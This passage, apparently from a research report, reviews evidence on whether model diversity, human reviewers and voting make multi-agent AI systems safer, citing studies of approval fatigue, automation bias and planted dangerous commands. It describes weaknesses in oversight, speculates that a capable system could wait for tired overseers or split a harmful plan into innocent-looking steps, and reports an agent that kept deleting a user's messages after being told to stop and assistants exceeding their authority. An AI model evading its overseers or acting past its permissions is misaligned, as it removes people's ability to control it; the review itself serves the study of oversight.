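Several research groups have tested whether using different models reduces shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models from five families using probes, which read a model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with a second kind of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

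Their formula explains why. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of faults that both miss from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Halving each checker's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces that share to 2.0 per cent. A hospital that has to choose may do better to buy a more accurate checker than one whose errors are less correlated with the other checker's.

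Chen found that when models were about equally good, combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three from the single best model. The gain in mathematics was smaller and may have been due to chance. When the models were of unequal quality, the weaker ones often outvoted the best. On hard questions, the majority vote of three models was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three. Kohli tried other ways of counting votes, including giving more weight to the more accurate judges, but the reliable methods recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy that the panel had lost through correlated errors.

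Another remedy is to look for shared errors directly. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. Both claims cannot be true, so if two models accept both, an overseer can tell that they share an error without knowing the answer. In some comparisons, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this method could prove that at least 11 per cent were. But it cannot detect an error when both models consistently give the same wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank jointly accepted claims by suspicion. Given a false claim and a true one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of data and about 65 per cent of the time on new kinds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

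Giving agents separate information addresses the forged notes more directly. Suppose one of the three agents phones the pharmacist instead of reading the note, still misses 10 per cent of frauds, and makes errors unrelated to those of the other two. The share of frauds that all three agents miss then falls from 5.0 to 0.5 per cent. But a majority vote loses this advantage, because the two agents who read the forged note can outvote the one who phoned. The majority would miss 6.2 per cent, slightly more than before. Separate information therefore helps most when one well-informed objection is enough to stop an order or send it to a person.

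The group comparison described earlier gives some support for separating information. Its largest gain came in financial analysis, where agents read different sources, but it did not measure how often one agent caught another's mistake. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that arise only when agents keep private information or serve different people, although it finds that some failures of shared systems, such as losing the common conversation history, then disappear. Lee and colleagues suggest hiding the group's overall position until agents have committed themselves, and rewarding those who contribute different information, but they do not test either idea. Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving minority answers and checking the evidence before a group finishes.

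Rewards for finding faults would give agents a reason to speak up. Suppose a checker earns $9 for reporting a real fault and loses $1 for a false alarm. It expects to profit from objecting whenever it thinks the chance of a fault is above 10 per cent, even if every other agent has approved the order. The debate experiments described earlier tested a version of this idea with people, since each debater had a reason to expose the other side's mistakes. Honest debaters still failed when they could not find the flaw. Similarly, a reward would not help an agent that believes the forged note, because it has no suspicion to report.

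## Do human participants make these systems safer?

A person might still stop a fraudulent order after every AI checker has approved it. Most research on people who work with AI, however, measures performance, or how often they get the right answer. Safety depends on how much serious harm the system fails to stop, and a person can improve one while making the other worse.

Suppose a hospital's AI agents take 10,000 actions in a month, and 200 of them are harmful. A reviewer who checks every action catches 70 per cent of the harmful ones, so 60 get through. She also wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the other 9,800, which stops 490 good actions. If her attention fades and she catches only 20 per cent of the harmful actions, 160 get through.

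| | Harmful actions that get through | Good actions blocked | Actions handled correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No reviewer | 200 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Attentive reviewer | 60 | 490 | 94.5% |
| Tired reviewer | 160 | 490 | 93.5% |

The attentive reviewer makes the system less accurate, because she blocks 490 good actions while preventing 140 harmful ones. She is still worth having if the average harmful action does more than 3.5 times as much harm as blocking a good one (490 / 140). When she is tired, she prevents only 40 harmful actions, and the ratio rises to about 12 if she still blocks 490 good ones. In practice she would probably block fewer, so her colleagues might find her easier to work with even though she protects the hospital less.

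A count of harmful actions also leaves out how bad the worst one is. If one of the 200 would delete every patient record, the reviewer's value depends largely on whether she catches that one.

A person can also make a system more accurate but less safe. Suppose an editor at a hospital corrects hundreds of small mistakes in the agents' reports, and the managers are so pleased that they remove an automatic limit on payments. If the editor then misses a huge fraudulent payment, the hospital is worse off, even though its reports are better.

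### People with AI against the better of the two

The main evidence on performance is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

The experiments covered tasks as different as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results into 370 *effect sizes*. An effect size, written *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If the typical spread on a test is 10 points, *g* = −0.23 means a loss of about 2.3 points.

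One study found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, which is called *augmentation*. But the combinations did worse than the better of people or AI alone, so on average there was no *synergy*, which would require outperforming both.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
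| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creative work | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The overall loss counts against Kaplan's claim that the whole is always more capable than its parts. About 85 per cent of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and only about 10 per cent came from creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The average gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant.

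The results differed most according to whether the people or the AI did better alone. One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI's advice. People who are worse than the AI sometimes reject its advice when it is right, because they can't judge it well.

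This is a problem for any system that relies on people to check AI that is more capable than they are. But the experiments tested a narrow form of cooperation. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, as many collective systems would. The average gain in those three was 0.22, which could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no reliable difference.

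Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average poorly predicts how any particular system will perform. The experiments also predate today's models and left out tasks that neither partner could do alone. For safety, the main limitation is that most of the experiments measured average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that rare errors can have extremely serious consequences in fields such as radiology. It may therefore make sense to keep people in the process even where AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent those errors, but the review doesn't establish whether they do.

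### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and argued that the studies had given people little opportunity to improve. In a typical study, people did 30 tasks in one session, without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions in which people received this *outcome feedback*.

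The average effect was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations to trust only if they find out whether the answers were right.

This evidence is tentative because none of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback. It is also hard to apply to safety. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to agree with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals about its quality. This improves average accuracy, but someone who learns that the AI is nearly always right may be less likely to object on the rare occasion when it is dangerously wrong.

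In a later medical trial, physicians gained little from access to a model that outperformed them, which fits the pattern in the original review. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the trial, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with the usual reference material and others with GPT-4 as well. The median scores were 74 per cent without the model and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial had only six cases and no real patients, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

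### Radiologists who used AI badly, and radiologists who used it well

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied the information given to professional radiologists. Seeing an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but seeing contextual information did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

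Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a scan and puts the odds of disease at three to one. The AI examines the same shadow and reaches the same odds. If the radiologist started with even odds and treats the two opinions as independent, she multiplies the odds and gets nine to one, or 90 per cent. But if the AI has only used the evidence she already considered, the odds are still three to one, or 75 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a person or the AI than to a person with AI advice.

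A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had a much better result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, the software first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the examinations with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

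| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed later that screening had missed, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

According to Sánchez, the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The fall in missed cancers could be due to chance, but the researchers had decided in advance that an increase of 20 per cent would be unacceptable, and the results made an increase that large unlikely. Counting missed cancers comes closer to measuring safety than average accuracy does, because missing a cancer could do serious harm. Nobody yet knows whether the AI reduced deaths from breast cancer or led to unnecessary treatment.

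Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its advice. A radiologist can look at a marked area of an image, but checking a complete diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. The Swedish system also directed more of the radiologists' attention to the riskiest cases. Both explanations for the trial's results are plausible, but the trial did not test them separately.

The trial shows that AI improved screening by radiologists, but it did not test whether the radiologists made the AI safer, which is the question that matters for collective systems. Testing that would require a third group of women whose images only the AI read.

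Another way to combine people and AI is to keep their judgements separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. It lets the AI flag cases without making the radiologists less likely to flag cases themselves.

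### When people follow the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
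|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. No patient's treatment depended on these ratings, and the suggestions were wrong much more often than real screening software is. The experiment therefore shows that the effect exists but doesn't measure its size in a clinic.

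The absence of a warning can also mislead people. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they had the AI's prompts. A person may therefore make different mistakes from the AI until they see its answer. The experiment was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that designers can lose the benefit of a separate human judgement by the way they present the AI's output.

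Training may not solve this. In another trial that Sánchez describes, physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial could not show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. Another experiment found that wrong advice did similar damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert.

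*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that relying on AI also wears down the abilities people need to oversee it. The paper builds on an idea that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an *irony of automation* in 1983. As a machine takes over the routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, and so is least prepared when the machine fails. The paper adds that careless approvals could affect later models, because developers commonly train models on human feedback.

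One study of colonoscopy in Poland offers some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. Experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study had no control group, so different patients or some other change could explain the fall.

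In 2022 Ben Green applied this kind of evidence to law. He examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people often could not do what the policies expected. In his view, such a policy can make things worse by giving false reassurance about a faulty algorithm and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it does. He proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its oversight works and get public approval. By this standard, adding a human voter or approver to a collective system counts as a safety measure only after someone has tested how many errors that person catches.

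### How people supervise AI agents

Software developers have supervised AI agents at work more than any other group, so most of the evidence comes from them. Their agents can edit files and run commands, and may ask for permission before each step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they're approving. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one practitioner admitted to often approving requests without much thought when in a hurry. Several others skipped the agent's written reasoning because it took too long to read.

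Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. The share they stopped fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

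The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. Adding the testers to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

People would probably do better in important work than these figures suggest. The testers were not using their own code and had little to lose. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands the classifier blocked, and Anthropic was defending its decision to replace manual approval as the default. But the results are strong evidence against relying on a long series of permission requests as a safeguard.

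People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

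Yan asked another group to set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved most of the requests. It blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unauthorised activity than the people who reviewed each action individually. Participants in every group felt they had a lot of control.

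The difference between 13.6 and 59.6 per cent doesn't show that ordinary users are better supervisors than professionals. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unauthorised, so people had frequent reminders to be careful. Users may also have welcomed some of the unauthorised actions. For instance, 88 per cent of the people who approved actions individually let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

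Approving each step is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Anthropic interprets the differences between new and experienced users as a change from approving every step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but the data don't show how much harm the users missed.

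People also seem to examine plans more carefully than individual commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents, but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. This gives some support to Drexler's idea that people should make a few large decisions. However, users may reject a plan because they want something different, so the high rejection rate doesn't prove that they notice dangerous plans.

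### Faults that look like success

Faults are hardest to catch in work that appears finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code contained a hidden fault but passed the basic tests the participants could run. The researchers had warned them that these tests didn't cover every requirement.

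In the first round, participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 per cent of the tasks that had one. After seeing how their work had actually performed, they fixed 51 per cent in the second round. Throughout, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the fault. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they had not.

Seeing an obvious fault seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a fault-free task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that reviewers who rarely see faults may soon stop looking for them.

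A clearer display may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In one early test, people worked with the agent to find how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with this display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

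### What helped people catch problems

People were most useful when they knew something the AI did not. Contextual information helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, but the AI's predictions did not. A pharmacist could expose the forged delivery notes in the earlier example, but a manager who saw only the paperwork probably couldn't. However, *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) argues that overseers need relevant information at the right moment more than a fuller record of everything the agent did.

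Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also spent longer on tasks in which they dealt with the hidden fault, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. They may have spent some of the extra time repairing the fault after finding it. But they also spent a larger share of their time on those tasks without typing, which is consistent with careful reading. A system that counts clicks or messages as evidence of oversight could therefore reward reviewers who read less carefully.

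In the opening example, a reviewer who spends one minute on each of 10,000 actions works for about 167 hours. Suppose the hospital instead uses an automated check to select the 500 riskiest actions, and these include 180 of the 200 harmful ones. The reviewer can now spend 20 minutes on each in the same total time. If she catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions she sees, she stops 162 and 38 get through, compared with 60 before. The Swedish trial used AI in a similar way. However, nobody reviews the 20 harmful actions the automated check missed, so the hospital still needs to examine a random sample of the actions it did not select.

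A reviewer who finds a problem must also be able to stop it. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to ask before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. No separate mechanism enforced her instructions, whereas one enforced the payment limits described earlier. Human authority is also more effective before an agent starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin their oversight when they configure an agent and plan its work. At that stage they can deny it access to the payroll, rather than rely on noticing a bad command later.

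Feedback has the most direct support in these studies, though none of it is conclusive. Berger and colleagues found better results in experiments that provided feedback, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved after seeing their mistakes. But those participants had also had more practice by then, and the study had no comparison group without feedback. Real harms may be too rare or take too long to appear to teach a reviewer much, so the hospital could insert harmless test cases and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would also measure how much protection the reviewers provide.

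### A test with many agents and abler models

None of these experiments tests people inside a large network of agents. Most pair one person with one AI system for a short task, whereas Kaplan's network could contain millions of agents. Some involve AI that is more capable than the people using it, such as GPT-4 in the trial with physicians, but that model was only offering advice. A more capable system trying to get its overseers to approve a harmful plan might wait until they were tired, or divide the plan into steps that each looked harmless.

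Researchers could test whether human participants make these systems safer by having 200 AI agents run a simulated hospital for a month. Of the agents' 100,000 actions, 100 would be harmful, ranging from small frauds to the deletion of every patient record. An observer could recognise half of the harmful actions individually, but would have to connect the work of several agents to recognise the rest. The researchers would instruct some agents to hide what they were doing. They would then compare three arrangements, all with the same automated checks.

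| Arrangement | What people do |
|---|---|
| Automated checks alone | Nothing |
| Routine approval | Approve or reject a steady stream of requests |
| Supported oversight | Investigate selected cases with separate records, enough time, the power to stop the agents and regular feedback |

Both groups of people would work the same number of hours. The researchers would repeat the test with models that were worse than the reviewers at the hospital's work, about as good, and much better. They would record how much harm got through, how much good work people blocked, and the worst single event in each run.

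The most important figure would be how many harmful actions people stopped after the automated checks missed them. If the checks caught 89 per cent, only 11 harmful actions would remain in each run, so the researchers would need dozens of runs to get a reliable answer. If people with proper support still stopped a large share of those 11, even with models much more capable than themselves, that would be good evidence that human participants make such systems safer. If they stopped almost none, safety would depend on the automated checks, and there would have to be another reason to include people, such as the values they bring.

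## Can a group of people give such a system its values?

Kaplan expects human participants to give his network their values by working in it, training personal agents, and voting on how it should behave. Suppose a hospital's AI agents answer calls from patients' relatives, and the hospital wants the values of its staff and patients to determine how much the agents tell callers.

| Route | What reaches the system | What can get lost |
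|---|---|---|
| Choices at work | Many decisions about real cases | The reasons for them, and the views of people who don't do the work |
| Personal agents | A prediction of what one person would decide | Unusual opinions and changes of mind |
| Votes | The group's answers to set questions | Strength of feeling, and the links between one answer and another |

Suppose the agents draft two replies for each caller and a nurse picks one. After a year, the system has thousands of examples, many involving details that no written rule covers. But a nurse who picks the shorter reply may be protecting the patient's privacy or may just be in a hurry. If the system learns only from her choice, it may become curt with everyone. Paid workers' choices between a model's answers are similarly opaque, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which argues that the public can more easily understand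 and debate written principles.

Approvals are even harder to interpret. The professional testers described earlier let through 86 per cent of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, so a system that took approval as endorsement would have wrongly learned that they endorsed those commands. In Kaplan's network, the payments would also shift solvers' choices towards the client's values.

### A thousand people and twenty thousand agents

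Voting lets people state what they want directly, but the result depends on who has a vote. If 1,000 people vote alongside 20,000 AI agents, the people hold 4.8 per cent of the votes. Even if the people all vote the same way, they lose whenever more than 10,500 agents vote the other way. If they split 600 to 400, they can change the result only when the agents' margin is below 200 votes. Agents that run on copies of one model may also vote as a bloc, which people seldom do.

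The hospital could count the votes of people and agents separately and also require a majority of the people. The agents could then block a rule but not impose one. The hospital would still have to decide which people to include, since patients' relatives have an interest in the rules too. Kaplan's 2018 design gives more weight to voters who stake more tokens, which favours people who have more tokens.

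If each agent speaks for an absent person, the electorate is 21,000 people, and 4.8 per cent is a fair share for the 1,000 who cast their own votes. But the other 20,000 might not recognise the votes cast for them as their own.

### How well an agent can stand in for a person

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) judges an agent that represents a person by its effect on the group's decision. The agent need not use the person's words, but the group should reach an outcome as good as it would have reached with the person present. This is a sensible standard, but it requires testing many decisions, because an agent that misjudges its person can still meet it whenever its vote makes no difference.

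Most studies test only whether the agent gives the same answers as the person, which is a simpler question. The best results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which has since been updated with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also completed surveys. The model then predicted survey answers it had not seen.

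| Prediction method | Answers matched |
|---|---:|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

The detailed information closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching how consistently people repeat their own answers. However, it did not improve predictions of how people behaved in economic games with real money, such as how much they shared with a stranger. An agent may therefore be able to predict what a person says about fairness but not how that person would act.

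Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested how well it predicted that person's answers in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. Its accuracy was 74.8 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent when it was given only demographic facts and 73.4 per cent when it was given nothing about the person. Random answers scored 62.9 per cent because the measure gives credit for near misses. Across people, the model's answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real ones.

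The two studies used different models, questions and measures, so their percentages are not comparable. Their results may differ partly because Park and colleagues predicted answers to a standard social survey, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions were new. An agent that votes on how a hospital should use AI would face new questions too.

Mistakes that all favour one side can change the result of a vote even when a larger number of mistakes, spread across both sides, would not. Suppose 52 per cent of the 20,000 absent people favour a rule. If their agents are right about 85 per cent of supporters and 85 per cent of opponents, the rule gets 0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.15 = 51.4 per cent and still passes. Now suppose the agents are always right about opponents but still mistake 15 per cent of supporters for opponents. They are right about 92 per cent of people overall, but the rule gets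 only 0.52 × 0.85 = 44.2 per cent and fails.

Models make such one-sided mistakes. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict how Americans voted in three presidential elections from short profiles of age, gender, race, education and politics. In 2020 both models were right about roughly 85 per cent of voters. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 put men's support for the Democrats 10.6 points too low, and in all three elections it predicted a gap between men and women about three times as large as the real one. Asking it five times didn't help, because it repeated the same answer for more than 99 per cent of voters. When the researchers told it not to under-represent the voter's racial community, its largest error for any racial group in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

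Leaving gender out of the profile reduced Claude's largest gender error by 42 per cent, but leaving out race made its racial errors worse. A designer would therefore have to test the effect of each fact before giving it to the agents. Agents that had interviewed their voters might do better than agents with these short profiles. Inaccurate AI representatives can also distort the results of ordinary majority voting much more than those of fairer methods, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025).

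Even an imperfect agent may represent someone better than a political party does. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained models on Brazilians' choices between pairs of policies, then used them to predict the same people's other choices. The models did better than a rule that assumed people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their side of politics. So these models, which were older ones, had picked up some opinions that cross party lines.

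In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) deployed personal agents on a public website. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and can then join debates without asking the user. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more similar to one another (0.745 on average) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that an agent's opinions can reflect the model's own tendencies instead of the information it has about the user.

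Users could correct anything their agent had written, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked, and it is impossible to tell which from the website. Low and colleagues also point out that debate is supposed to change people's minds, which is unlikely if they don't take part.

The agents cannot simply do the rethinking for them either. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) examined 1,980 debates among groups of five AI agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. The debates were about as orderly as human ones, but the agents' views became only slightly more consistent with one another, and mainly on practical questions rather than contested ethical ones. Flechtner concludes that language models can support human debate, but that the evidence does not justify treating them as debaters in their own right.

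### When a majority contradicts itself

Suppose every vote is faithful. A hospital committee of three must decide whether its agents may share patient records with a university. All three members agree that the hospital should share them only if the research is valuable enough (P) and the records will be secure (Q).

| Member | P: valuable enough | Q: secure | P and Q: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
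| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Patient | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". This is the *discursive dilemma*. If the hospital gives its agents all three majority answers as instructions, the agents have to decide which one to ignore.

Changing how votes are counted would not remove the problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that no procedure can meet three conditions and always produce a rational set of group judgements. The conditions are that the procedure accepts any rational set of opinions from each member, treats all members equally, and decides every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A set is rational if it answers every question, contains no contradiction and includes whatever follows from its answers.

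Groups avoid this problem by giving something up. The committee could vote only on P and Q and accept the conclusion that follows, but the hospital would then share the records against the wishes of two of the three members. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers using this method give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, although all three oppose doing so. The committee could instead vote only on sharing the records, but the agents would then have no agreed reasons to apply to the next request. It could also let the chair settle contradictions, or keep talking until the members' views are closer together. Whoever chooses the method can determine the result without voting.

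A related problem arises when people rank options. Majorities can go round in a circle, as they did with the three factory sites in Drexler's case. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and two people, no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out:

1. The method works for any rankings that people might have.
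2. It always produces a group ranking, perhaps with ties but never a circle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.
5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Few hospitals would want to give up the third or fourth condition. A hospital could relax the first if everyone's rankings followed one scale, such as from strict to lenient privacy, because majority preferences would then not form a circle. It could relax the second by asking for a winner instead of a full ranking, but when there is a circle, a majority will prefer another option whichever option wins.

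The fifth is the easiest to give up. Suppose three people prefer rule A to rule B and two prefer B, so A wins. Someone then proposes rule C, and the hospital gives two points for each first place and one for each second. The three rank the rules A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. B now wins with 7 points to A's 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This is especially dangerous when AI agents draft the options, because an agent could change the winner by adding a proposal that has no chance of winning.

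Asking people to grade each option instead of ranking the options also avoids Arrow's result, because grades contain information that his framework leaves out. Adding an option then doesn't change how the others compare, as long as people keep their grades for those the same. But the hospital has to assume that one person's "good" means the same as another's, and people may exaggerate their grades to get their way.

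### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, tested voting as a way to give a real model its values. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which replaces the company's written principles for training a model with principles from the public.

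1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.
2. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant and unclear statements, which left 275.
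4. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other.
5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. They reworded these as principles and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's.

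The cut-off score was 0.723. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off. A statement with 95 and 40 per cent support would score 0.38, even if most participants agreed with it. This scoring protects each group from the other, but it doesn't protect a minority spread across both.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on meeting the needs of people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well as the other model in mathematics and general knowledge. People who talked to both models found them about equally helpful and harmless.

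The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the whole spectrum from left to right. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. People can want an AI to be impartial without wanting it to share their views, so this is not necessarily a failure. But it means a system can follow the public's rules for AI without having the public's values.

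The trial is good evidence that public input can change a model with little loss of ability. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the participants wanted, because Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely it followed its principles. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. Because the participants voted on each statement separately, the discursive dilemma could arise here too, and the model would then have to make a choice that the voters had not made.

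Later work has taken up parts of this. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) combines public input with expert knowledge. *C3AI* (2025) offers ways to write and evaluate constitutions, and noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. Low and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements a group can agree on. In a large British study, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. This method keeps people in the debate, but they have to find time to take part.

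### Agreeing only on the rules

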